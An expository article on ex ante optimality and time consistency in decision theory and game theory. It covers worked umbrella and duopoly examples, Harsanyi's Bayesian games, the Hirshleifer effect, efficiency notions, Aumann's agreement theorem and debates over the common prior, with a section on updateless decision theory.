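# Ex ante optimality and time consistency in game theory and economics

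## Planning ahead and deciding at the time

In decision theory, game theory and economics, a policy is *ex ante optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected payoff before the decision maker has learned anything. A plan is *time-consistent* if the planner still wants to carry out its later steps when their time comes. It is easy to prove that the best plan is time-consistent for one person with steady aims and a good memory, in a world that does not react to her plans. In other settings, the best plan is often not time-consistent. A government may do well to promise low taxes on factories, but prefer high taxes once investors have built the factories. A driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next may set out with the best plan and doubt it at every exit. Game theorists and economists have studied such cases since the 1950s. Since 2009, a smaller group of writers has defended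 *updateless decision theory*, which holds that an agent should follow the policy that was best at the outset, even if it never promised to.

### An umbrella and a forecast

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule for what to do in every situation the decision maker might face. An act is what she does in one of those situations. For example, "carry the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leave it if dry" is a policy, and picking up the umbrella this morning is an act.

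Say that it rains on 40% of days and that the forecast is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. Carrying the umbrella costs 1, in some unit of nuisance, and getting wet costs 5. The forecast is "rain" on 44% of days (32% on which it does rain, 12% on which it does not). It is "dry" on the other 56%, including the 8% of all days on which it rains after all. That leaves four possible policies, with these average daily costs:

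| Policy | Cost from days with a "rain" forecast | Cost from days with a "dry" forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Always carry | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Never carry | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 1.60 | 0.56 | 2.16 |

Following the forecast is the best policy. Now suppose she sets no policy and decides each morning after hearing the forecast. After "rain", the chance of rain is 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, so her expected loss is 3.64 if she leaves the umbrella at home and 1 if she carries it. After "dry", the chance of rain is 0.08/0.56, or about 14%, so her expected loss is 0.71 if she leaves it and still 1 if she carries it. She therefore carries it after "rain" and leaves it after "dry", as she would under the best policy.

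Economists distinguish three stages at which a strategy can be evaluated. *Ex ante* means before any private information arrives, *interim* means after a player has received her own information but not anyone else's, and *ex post* means after everything is known. A card player is at the ex ante stage before the deal, at the interim stage once she has looked at her own hand, and at the ex post stage when all the hands lie face up. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) measure a strategy's worth differently at each stage. The ex ante measure averages over everyone's private information, the interim measure averages only over the other players' information, and the ex post measure requires no averaging.

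### Why the plan and the act agree

Each total in the table is one number from the "rain" column plus one from the "dry" column, and every combination is available. The smallest total must therefore consist of the smallest number in each column. The general proof is the same observation in symbols. Write x for what the decision maker observes, θ for what she does not know, u for her utility, and s(x) for the act that policy s prescribes after x. The expected utility of the policy is

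EU(s) = Σₓ P(x) · [ Σ_θ P(θ | x) · u(s(x), θ) ]

The bracket is the expected utility of the act s(x) for someone who has seen x and revised her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Since s(x) appears only in the term for x, choosing the best act for each observation maximizes every term, and therefore the sum. *Bayes Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) gives this argument in three lines.

The converse also holds, with one exception. If a policy prescribes an inferior act after some x, replacing that act raises the sum by P(x) times the improvement, so the policy was not ex ante optimal unless P(x) is zero. An ex ante optimal policy can therefore prescribe any act, however bad, after a forecast that never comes. This is a technicality in the umbrella case, but it matters in games, because a threat that works is also an instruction for a situation that never arises.

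A *game tree*, or extensive form, shows who moves when and with what information. For example, Ana picks the café or the park, and then Bo picks one of the two. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that the player moving there cannot tell apart. Bo's two points form one information set if he cannot see where Ana went, and two separate sets if he can. A player has *perfect recall* if she never forgets what she knew or did earlier in the game.

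Suppose a decision maker with perfect recall is following the best plan. At an information set X, which had a positive probability of arising, she finds that another way of continuing would be better. She could have included that continuation in her original plan. The amended plan differs from the old one only when X arises, so its expected utility is higher by the probability of X times the gain. This contradicts the assumption that the old plan was best. Perfect recall matters because she can carry out the amended plan only if she can tell, at every later step, whether she came through X.

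Conversely, under perfect recall, a time-consistent strategy is optimal. The information sets at which she might make her first decision are separate cases whose probabilities depend on chance alone, so a plan that is best in each case is best overall. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, and Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, both call it well known that under perfect recall a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. Time consistency here concerns only the points that can arise if she follows the strategy. Battigalli suggests reading its instructions for other points as her expectation of what she would do if she departed from it.

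### What the proof takes for granted

The utility u is the same at every stage, which excludes the most familiar kind of inconsistency, where tastes change over time. The economist Robert Strotz began the study of that kind in the 1950s. Its standard example is the hyperbolic discounter, who resolves in the evening to get up early but in the morning wants ten more minutes in bed. This inconsistency is not very puzzling, because the person wants different things at different times.

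Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule. If the umbrella's owner ignored a "dry" forecast and still put the chance of rain at 40%, she would carry the umbrella every day, even though she could have worked out beforehand that it was better to leave it at home after a "dry" forecast. According to *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, an expected-utility maximizer who assigns new probabilities after each event has to use Bayes' rule if she wants her later choices to match her earlier plans.

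Less obviously, the decision maker has to maximize *expected* utility. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) gives an example in which she does not. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. She wins a prize if the ball drawn is green. If it is not green, she learns this and then bets on amber or blue for the same prize. She judges every option by the worst mix of balls the urn might hold.

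Before the draw, planning to bet on blue looks better because she then has a known two-thirds chance of winning, on blue or green, while planning to bet on amber might give her as little as one-third. Once she hears that the ball is not green, amber is better, because its chance is at least one-third while the urn may hold no blue balls. The reversal comes from judging plans by their worst case, not from a change in her tastes or anyone's reaction to her. A worst case, unlike an average, is not a sum of separate terms, so the prize for green affects how she ranks amber and blue. For an expected-utility maximizer, that prize adds the same amount to both plans and cancels out.

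Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, describes the general choice such people face. They must give up either dynamic consistency (the agreement between earlier and later rankings) or *consequentialism*, which in decision theory is unrelated to the moral doctrine and requires preferences after an event to ignore past acts, forgone payoffs and events that did not happen. Expected utility with Bayesian updating satisfies both conditions.

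### What breaks the agreement

Even an expected-utility maximizer with fixed tastes and correct beliefs may later want to abandon her own best plan. The most common reason is that other people react to what they expect her to do later. Suppose a teacher wants her students to study but would rather not spend a weekend marking. Before term, her best policy is to hold an exam, since students who expect one will study. By the morning of the exam they have already studied, and cancelling it would save her the marking. The proof fails here because the chance that the students have studied depends on the policy, so P is no longer a fixed set of weights. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made this point about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, contrasting "a game against nature", where planning methods built on the simple case work, with a game against people who form expectations.

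Economists say that the teacher has *discretion* if she chooses the best action at each date, taking past decisions and other people's expectations as given. She makes a *commitment* if she takes an earlier step that others can react to and that makes the later action certain or much more attractive. For example, she could hand the exam over to an outside board before term.

The *normal form* of a game is a table that lists the players' whole strategies and the resulting payoffs. If Bo can see where Ana went, he has four strategies in that table (always the café, always the park, join her, avoid her); if he cannot, he has two. In lecture slides from Osaka City University, the players write down their strategies and submit them to a referee, and students are left to consider whether this is equivalent to playing the game over time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each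 player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. If Ana and Bo care most about being together and choose without seeing each other, both going to the café is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the park.

Forgetting can make the best plan made in advance conflict with the best choice at the time, even when only one person is deciding. In an example that Battigalli adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, a woman can take 3 or enter a game of chance that gives her 2. In the game, she sees the result of a coin toss and either keeps the 2 or stakes it. If she stakes it, she forgets how the coin fell and must name a side. She gets 5 for correctly naming heads, 6 for correctly naming tails, and nothing if she is wrong. Her best plan is to enter, keep the 2 after heads, and stake it after tails and name tails, which is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average. Yet when she sees heads,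 she would like to stake the 2 and name heads, for 5. She cannot add this to her plan, because when she has to name a side she no longer knows how the coin fell.

Researchers disagree about whether this should count as a failure of the plan. Battigalli doubts that a woman who has just seen heads could intend to name heads later, since by then she will believe that she kept to her plan and will name tails. Piccione and Rubinstein consider the plan inconsistent, though they acknowledge that their test assumes she can commit to a future course of action.

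The agreement also fails when **the payoff in one branch depends on what she would do in another**. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) wrote one such case, Counterfactual Mugging, as a short computer program. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks her for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses her $100. In the sum above, the term for tails now depends on what she does after heads, so she can no longer maximize each term separately.

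### Two ideas from outside economics

*Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, grew out of Dai's post. A policy maps observations to actions, and a UDT agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it held before its observations. It therefore pays the $100. In Galanis's terms, it gives up consequentialism and keeps its choices in line with its plan. When the terms of the sum do separate, UDT and ordinary updating agree. In one of Dai's examples, five red and five white balls are drawn one by one from an urn, and the agent is scored on the probability it gives to red each time. The best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule.

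In *Newcomb's problem*, an older puzzle about prediction, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both always gives you $1,000 more, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. The philosophical blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both even when the boxes are transparent, while granting that almost everyone who takes only one box ends up with a million. A choice is *Newcomb-like* if something that matters depends on a prediction of the choice, or on a similar reasoner, rather than on the choice's effects.

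### Two opposite uses of "consistent"

The word *consistent* will confuse anyone who reads both economists and advocates of UDT. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the decision in each period is the best one, given what has already happened and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. The teacher who cancels every exam has a consistent policy in this sense, and her students never study. Kydland and Prescott call the better plan, holding the exam no matter what, inconsistent. As they write in a later chapter on optimal taxation, a planner who solves the problem again after the first period gets an answer that conflicts with the original plan.

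On LessWrong, the online forum where UDT was developed, the labels are reversed. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given an early chance to commit, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. By that definition, the teacher who cancels is dynamically inconsistent, and UDT is the proposed solution.

Economists do not use uniform terms either. Yuan, Miller and Chen (2006), in *The Making of Optimal and Consistent Policy*, found the ex ante optimal plan called both "commitment optimum path" and "Ramsey policy", and plans that a planner would keep when re-planning called both "feedback solution" and "sustainable plan".

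## Two firms with private costs: Harsanyi's Bayesian games

Two firms sell the same product, and each must set its price and output without knowing the other's costs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, used this example to introduce Bayesian games. Until then, game theorists had nearly always assumed that every player knew the rules of the game, including everyone's payoffs.

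The obstacle was an infinite regress. Firm 1's best choice depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since that belief will affect what firm 2 does. The next layer is what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and the layers continue without end. If beliefs are probabilities, even the second layer is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The mathematician Robert Aumann had shown how to define such objects rigorously, but Harsanyi thought any model built on them would be extremely cumbersome.

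### A lottery before the game

Harsanyi modeled ignorance of the rules as ignorance of the outcome of a chance event. His version of the duopoly begins with four random draws. One determines firm 1's costs and financial resources, and another determines how much firm 1 finds out about firm 2. The other two do the same for firm 2. Both firms know the joint probabilities of the four draws, but each sees only the two results that concern itself. Those two results are the firm's *type*, which is everything it privately knows. The firms then act. A strategy gives an action for every type a firm might have, such as "produce a lot if our costs are low and a little if they are high".

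The firms now know all the rules, including the odds in the lottery. They are like card players who know the deck but not each other's hands, and game theory already had methods for such games. Other kinds of ignorance can be modelled the same way. If firm 1 does not know whether firm 2 can build a second plant, the model can let firm 2 build one in every case, but give it a payoff so low that it would never choose to in the cases where it could not.

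The regress disappears because the lottery's probabilities determine every layer of belief. Suppose that each firm's costs are either low or high, with probability 0.4 that both are low, 0.4 that both are high, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. A low-cost firm then assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to its rival having low costs too. It also knows that a low-cost rival assigns probability 0.8 to facing a low-cost firm, while a high-cost rival assigns this only 0.2. It therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival's belief is 0.8 and a 20% chance that it is 0.2. The firm can calculate the third and all later layers from the same four probabilities.

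The lottery is a fair substitute for the real situation only if each player's actual beliefs match those she would get by updating the lottery's probabilities on her own type. Economists call these probabilities the *common prior*, and they disagree about whether real people's beliefs have to come from a common prior.

Harsanyi described the lottery in more than one way. In the *prior-lottery* model, chance first picks the firms from populations of possible firms. An outside observer would see the situation this way if she knew everything that both firms know and nothing that only one of them knows. In the *posterior-lottery* model, which the economist Reinhard Selten suggested to him, each possible type is a separate player. After all the players choose their actions, a lottery picks one to fill each firm's role, and the rest get nothing. If firm 1 has one possible type and firm 2 has two,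 this game has three players. A low chance of being picked reduces the expected payoffs of all a type's options in the same proportion, so its best choice stays the same.

Harsanyi considered these models essentially equivalent, though each required some pretence. In one, firm 2 is a single player that exists before chance draws its type, so for a while it does not know its own costs. In Selten's version, every player knows its type from the start, but some of the players do not exist. Battigalli's lecture slides *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (2023) call the ex ante stage "only a metaphor", because nobody really assumes that the players begin equally ignorant and then learn their types.

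### Best on average and best for each type

Harsanyi's Theorem I shows that, if the other players' strategies are fixed, a firm's best strategy is the same whether one evaluates it at the ex ante stage or after the firm has learned its type. If the ex ante stage is a fiction, a difference between the two would be awkward.

Let p(t) be the probability that the player has type t, and let s(t) be the action that strategy s prescribes for that type. Let V(a, t) be the expected payoff of action a to type t, averaged over the other players' types and the actions that their strategies prescribe. The ex ante value of the strategy is

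U(s) = Σₜ p(t) · V(s(t), t)

This sum has the same form as the one in the umbrella example, with the player's type in place of the forecast and the rival's hidden costs in place of the weather. The same proof shows that a strategy is ex ante optimal exactly when it gives every type that has positive probability its best action.

The proof requires only that one type's payoff not depend on what the strategy prescribes for another type. In the formula, V(a, t) contains the action of type t and no other part of s. Fixing the opponents' strategies guarantees this, because the opponents then cannot react to a change in s.

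A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every type of every player does the best it can against the others' strategies. If all types have positive probability, the theorem shows that this is the same as a Nash equilibrium in the table of whole strategies and average payoffs. Economists can therefore look for equilibria at whichever stage is more convenient.

The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many states of the world. In *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, Hellman and Levy discuss games that have no equilibrium in well-behaved strategies across all the states together, but do have one within each set of states that the players commonly know to contain the true one. They also construct a case in which people could not agree to trade ex ante but would at the interim stage. They prove that neither anomaly occurs under a technical condition on what the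 players can commonly know.

### The duopoly in numbers

Suppose the two firms choose quantities at the same time, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Firm 1 produces at no cost. Firm 2's cost per unit is 0 or 6 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. Let firm 1 produce *q* units, and let firm 2 produce *a* units if its cost is 0 and *b* units if it is 6.

A low-cost firm 2 earns a(12 − q − a), which is largest at a = (12 − q)/2. A high-cost firm 2 earns b(6 − q − b), which is largest at b = (6 − q)/2. Firm 1 does not know which type it faces, so it responds to the average of a and b, m. Its expected profit is q(12 − q − m), and its best output is (12 − m)/2. The three conditions all hold only at q = 5, a = 3.5 and b = 0.5. Firm 2 then earns 12.25 if its cost is low and 0.25 if it is high, an average of 6.25, while firm 1 expects to earn 25.

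An adviser who designed firm 2's strategy before anyone knew its cost would choose the same outputs. If firm 1 makes 5, firm 2's average profit is ½ · a(7 − a) + ½ · b(1 − b), where a is its output when its cost is low and b its output when its cost is high. Each output appears in only one term, so the adviser can maximize the terms separately, which gives a = 3.5 and b = 0.5.

The agreement does not extend to the ex post stage. Firm 1 would wish it had made 4.25 if it learned that its rival was making 3.5, and 5.75 if it learned that its rival was making 0.5. In an *ex post equilibrium*, no player has such regrets, whatever the types turn out to be. The lecture notes from Brown University show that some games have no ex post equilibrium. In their example, one player's best action depends on the other's type, which she cannot see.

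### When the rival can read the rule

Now suppose that firm 2 can bind itself to a rule for both cases before it learns its cost, and that firm 1 reads the rule before choosing its own output. Firm 1 still does not know firm 2's cost, so it again responds to the average, with q = 6 − (a + b)/4. Firm 2's average profit is

½ · a(12 − q − a) + ½ · b(6 − q − b), where q = 6 − (a + b)/4

This simplifies to ½ · [6a − a² − b² + (a + b)²/4], which is largest at a = 4.5 and b = 1.5.

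| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output (low cost, high cost) | Firm 2's profit (low cost, high cost) | Firm 2's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 cannot see the rule | 5 | 3.5, 0.5 | 12.25, 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Firm 1 sees the rule | 4.5 | 4.5, 1.5 | 13.50, 0 | 6.75 |

Firm 2 gains because the threat of higher output makes firm 1 cut back. But a high-cost firm 2 makes no profit, because it sells its 1.5 units at a price of 6, which equals its unit cost. With firm 1 making 4.5 units, it would rather make 0.75 and earn about 0.56. Its extra output has helped to keep firm 1's output low, but the benefit goes to the low-cost firm 2 that it might have been. The woman who hands over $100 in Counterfactual Mugging is in a similar position.

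A low-cost firm 2 would also like to break the rule, since making 3.75 would raise its profit from 13.5 to about 14.06. If firm 1 expected such cheating, it would go back to making 5, and firm 2 would lose its advantage. The proof no longer applies because q now depends on both parts of the rule, so the payoff in each case does too. The simplified formula contains the product of a and b, so firm 2's best choice of one output depends on the other.

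### Bargaining after the types are known

Bargainers choose their strategies jointly, so they do not take each other's as fixed. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi argued that the normal form is often a "highly unsatisfactory" description of such games. He supported this with a numerical example in which two players, each with two possible types, state the payoffs they demand. In the example, what a player keeps can differ from her gross payoff.

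In an invented example of the difficulty, two sisters must agree on how to divide 100, and they get nothing if they fail. One of them will lose half her share to tax. Each was equally likely to be taxed, but they know which one it is by the time they bargain. The standard theory of bargaining, the mathematician John Nash's solution, selects the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains.

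In the normal form, these gains are averages over both cases. The best agreement gives everything to whichever sister is untaxed, since then no money goes in tax. Each sister expects ½ × 100 = 50, compared with ½ × 50 + ½ × 25 = 37.5 from an equal split. But the taxed sister knows she is taxed and would get nothing, so she has no reason to sign. If Nash's solution is instead applied to the bargaining that actually takes place, the untaxed sister keeps x and the other keeps (100 − x)/2. The product of these amounts is largest when x is 50, so they split the money equally and keep 50 and 25 after tax.

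According to Harsanyi, the normal form always describes a game with "immediate commitment", as if the players could bind themselves before learning their types. A Bayesian game has "delayed commitment", because the players can bind themselves only after learning them. He proposed replacing the normal form with a *semi-normal form*, which has the same strategies but gives a separate expected payoff for each type. Theorem I still holds, but it concerns one player's best reply and does not justify trading one type's loss against another's gain in a joint agreement.

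Harsanyi and Selten later built a bargaining theory on this idea in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. Their version of Nash's product multiplies the gains of every type, each raised to the power of that type's probability. An agreement that leaves any type with no gain makes the product zero, so the sisters would again divide the money equally. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the theory's axioms. Most are adapted from Nash's, but two are new and concern types, including what happens when one type is split into two. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) derived a different generalization of Nash's solution from three other axioms, so moving to the interim stage does not by itself determine how types should share the gains.

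### News that destroys insurance

The sisters would have done better on average if they had signed before they knew who would be taxed. People who want insurance also do better to sign before they know who will suffer the loss. Suppose that two growers each own an orchard, and that a late frost will destroy the crop in one of the orchards, with equal chance, while the other yields 100. Both growers dislike risk, so they would agree to share the surviving crop and have 50 each. But if a perfect forecast identifies the doomed orchard before they sign, the lucky grower will refuse to share. The forecast saves no fruit, so before it is made, each grower faces an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a sure 50.

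This is the *Hirshleifer effect*. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer asked how much a community of similarly placed people should pay an outsider to tell them all which future state will occur. His answer was "NONE" (quoted in Still Titled's *social value of homo economicus*, 2009). The growers should even be willing to pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they have signed.

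Still Titled's post objects that this conclusion defies common sense and experience. Information is often useful to a whole community, but usually because people can do something with it besides trade. If the growers could protect the trees once they knew where the frost would strike, the forecast might be worth more to them than the insurance. The umbrella owner can act on her forecast, which lowers her average daily cost from 1.00 to 0.84. It can't hurt her because she is free to ignore it, but a grower can't protect himself that way because the other grower has heard the forecast too.

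### Efficiency at each stage

Economists call an arrangement efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. When people have private information, whether an arrangement is efficient depends on when their welfare is measured. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six notions of efficiency. They considered the ex ante, interim and ex post stages, each with and without *incentive constraints*, which arise because people will reveal private information only if it suits them.

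Ex ante efficiency depends on each person's average payoff over all her possible types. For interim efficiency, a change is an improvement only if no possible type loses by it. Ex post efficiency depends on the payoffs in each combination of types separately. A change that helps some types and hurts none also raises someone's average payoff and lowers no one's, provided that the types it helps have positive probability. An arrangement that is efficient ex ante is therefore efficient at the interim stage. The converse fails because an average can rise while one type loses.

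Suppose a law requires firm 2 to publish its cost before the firms choose their outputs. If the cost is low, each firm will produce 4 units and earn 16. If it is high, firm 1 will produce 6 units, which brings the price down to 6, and firm 2 will produce nothing.

| Expected profit | Cost stays secret | Cost is public |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Firm 2, before it learns its cost | 6.25 | 8 |
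| Firm 2 with low cost | 12.25 | 16 |
| Firm 2 with high cost | 0.25 | 0 |

Before firm 2 learns its cost, both firms would vote for the law. Afterwards, a high-cost firm 2 would vote against it. If the law and secrecy are the only two options, secrecy is inefficient ex ante but efficient at the interim stage.

Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how private information limits what people can achieve by contract, especially how much depends on whether they commit before or after they learn it. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone would vote to abandon a rule even though it is efficient given the incentive constraints. This can happen because efficiency is defined by the interests of every type that might have been present, but only the types that are present can vote. They call a rule *durable* if it can withstand such a vote, and prove that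 some rules are both efficient and durable.

Voting can also reveal what people know. Suppose firm 2 could veto the law after learning its cost. A low-cost firm 2 would let the law pass, because it gains from publication. Firm 1 would therefore infer from a veto that firm 2's cost was high, and would make 6 units, just as it would have under the law.

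## Two people who bet: the common prior

In Harsanyi's model, all the players start with the same probabilities, and these come to differ only because each player learns something the others do not. Card players are in this starting position before the deal, but two firms that have always known their own costs never were, so for them the ex ante stage exists only in the model.

When two people are willing to bet against each other, it matters whether they ever actually held the common prior. If they started from the same probabilities, each one's willingness to bet is evidence the other should take into account, and the bet may fall through once both have done so. If nobody ever held those probabilities, it is less clear why they should back out.

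### A bet that falls through

Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and a ticket pays 1 if the state is 1 or 4. Ana learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Bo learns only whether the state is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. The true state is 1, so Ana knows the state is 1 or 2 and puts the chance that the ticket pays at 1/2. Bo knows the state is 1, 2 or 3 and puts the chance at 1/3.

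At a price of 0.40, Ana would like to buy the ticket from Bo, and Bo would like to sell it. But suppose they first announce their probabilities. Bo learns nothing from Ana's "1/2", because she would have said it in any state. Bo's "1/3" rules out state 4, in which he would have said 1. Ana had already ruled out state 4, so she says "1/2" again. In state 3, Bo's announcement would have left her with only that state, and she would have said 0 instead. Bo therefore rules out state 3 and raises his probability to 1/2, so he no longer wants to sell at 0.40.

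Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A fact is *common knowledge* if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann used the example of Ana and Bo to show that it isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. Before either of them spoke, Ana knew that Bo's probability was 1/3, and Bo knew that hers was 1/2. But these probabilities were not common knowledge, because Bo thought that the state might be 3, and in that state Ana would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

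For the proof, let M be the smallest event that is common knowledge. A *cell* of someone's information is a set of states they cannot tell apart. M is made up of whole cells of Ana's information, and also of whole cells of Bo's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana gives event A probability q. Then she gives it probability q in each of her cells C inside M, so P(A and C) = q · P(C). Adding up over those cells gives P(A and M) = q · P(M), so q is the probability of A given M. The same reasoning applies to Bo's probability, so it is also q. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* gives the intuition that if you know your probability will be q whatever else you learn, it must already be q.

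Aumann expected people who keep exchanging probabilities to end up agreeing. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in their survey *Agreeing to Disagree*, credit Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with proving this for a finite number of states. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. In the survey's example, two scientists start out 75% sure of something false, run different experiments, and exchange estimates until they agree that it is 78% likely.

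The theorem also needs more than a shared prior. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman lists further assumptions in the proof, including that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share and that both update by Bayes' rule. He constructs cases in which people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities but disagree because one of these assumptions fails.

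### Why a tip should not lead to a trade

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to markets. In Bonanno and Nehring's summary of the Milgrom-Stokey theorem, two traders agree on an ex ante efficient allocation of goods and then receive private information. After that, there is no transaction that they commonly know they are both willing to make.

The argument resembles the one for a single planner with a good memory. If there were such a transaction, the traders could have added a clause to their original agreement requiring them to carry it out whenever M arises. Each trader would gain in each of her cells inside M, so both would have expected at the outset to gain from the clause. The original agreement would therefore have been inefficient.

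A trader with a private tip therefore has trouble profiting from it, since anyone she approaches should wonder what she knows. Yet people seem to speculate all the time. According to *Events Concerning Knowledge*, almost every author on speculative trade starts with this mismatch and then goes on to "spoil" the standard model in some way.

One way to do so is to drop the common prior. In an example from Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003), an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is worth 1, so she values it at 4/3. A buyer thinks there is only a one-third chance of this, so he values it at 5/3. Neither has private information. Both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2, and this can be common knowledge because neither regards the other's opinion as evidence about the asset's value.

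### Gul's objection and Aumann's reply

Harsanyi held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, a view economists call the *Harsanyi doctrine*. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against it, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

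In 1987 Aumann used the doctrine more ambitiously, to present a kind of equilibrium as a consequence of Bayesian rationality. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one yields, she gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if neither does, both get 0. A mediator picks at random among the three outcomes in which at least one driver yields, and tells each driver only what she herself should do. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so she gets 5 by going and would get 4 by yielding. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so she expects 2.5 whatever she does. Neither has a reason to disobey, which makes the arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. Aumann proved that rational players with a common prior over everything relevant, including their own choices, act as if they were following such a mediator.

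In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul replied that the model can be read in two ways, neither of which supports this claim. On the first reading, the model only records what the players now believe about the world and each other, so the priors are a by-product of the notation and an assumption about them has no clear meaning. On the second, the prior stage really took place, so the priors have a meaning, but nothing guarantees that they were the same. Gul called this literal reading "distinctively non-Bayesian". Bayesian decision theory derives a person's probabilities from her own preferences and does not require them to match anyone else's. Gul also thought it odd for players to have prior probabilities for their own actions. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) sets out the exchange.

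In a reply the same year, Aumann argued that the prior stage can be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often depend on situations that never existed. He showed that if people with the same information always assign the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the first condition restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only those who already accept it. His objection seems right. The prior stage can be useful even if it is imaginary, but Aumann needed a reason to think that people would agree at that stage.

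Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have her own utilities but not her own probabilities, when the standard theory derives both from her choices. One practical answer comes from Mailath and Samuelson (2019), who complain in *Learning under Diverse World Views* that models with different priors put "virtually no discipline" on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. A modeller could then explain almost anything by choosing suitable priors. But as Hédoin notes in discussing Morris's arguments, a modeller who can choose people's tastes has much the same freedom.

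Harsanyi also hoped that rational principles, such as treating similar possibilities as equally likely, would determine everyone's prior. Hédoin argues that this cannot work for social events unless everyone already accepts the principles. What Ana should expect Bo to do depends on what Bo believes. If she doubts that he follows the principles, she has no reason to use them to predict what he will do.

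### The empty shells

Aumann had once tried to show that people must agree if one goes back far enough. *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (Gilboa 1992) explains why his argument appeared in a 1985 draft of the paper on correlated equilibrium but not in the published version. People may hold different probabilities because they have learned different things or were born with different genes. Aumann therefore imagines each player before she has received even her genes, as an "empty shell" that can reason but does not know which person it will become. Nothing distinguishes the shells, so they must have the same prior, and everything they receive later, including genes, counts as information.

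Gilboa doubts several steps. One could just as well ask why the shells should be alike as why they should differ. And if a shell has no desires, it has no preferences among bets from which to infer its probabilities.

Aumann himself found the decisive flaw. Suppose each shell believes, "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1." Their beliefs are identically worded, yet the shells disagree about which of them is more likely to become player 1. Naming the shells *a* and *b* would remove the word "I" from their beliefs, but each shell would then have to know which one it is, and this knowledge would make them different again.

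The shells also cannot start without that knowledge and acquire it later. If a voice on the radio announces that the shell by the window is David, this does not help a shell that does not know it is by the window. Gilboa concludes that rational shells cannot be in exactly the same position and then learn who they are. He adds that the same problem weakens arguments in moral philosophy that rely on an "original position", in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

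Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, gives people beliefs about where their priors came from, an approach that does not need identical shells. Someone might think, for example, that a gene made him an optimist and that the gene is unrelated to how things will turn out. He would then have trouble defending his optimism against a pessimist with a different gene. Hanson concludes that if two Bayesians agree closely enough on how they came by their priors, those priors cannot differ.

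### Testing present beliefs

Even if there was never a prior stage, we can ask whether people's current beliefs *could* have come from a common prior. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, points out that the answer depends only on those beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. So interim beliefs determine whether the common prior assumption holds, even though it seems to concern the ex ante stage.

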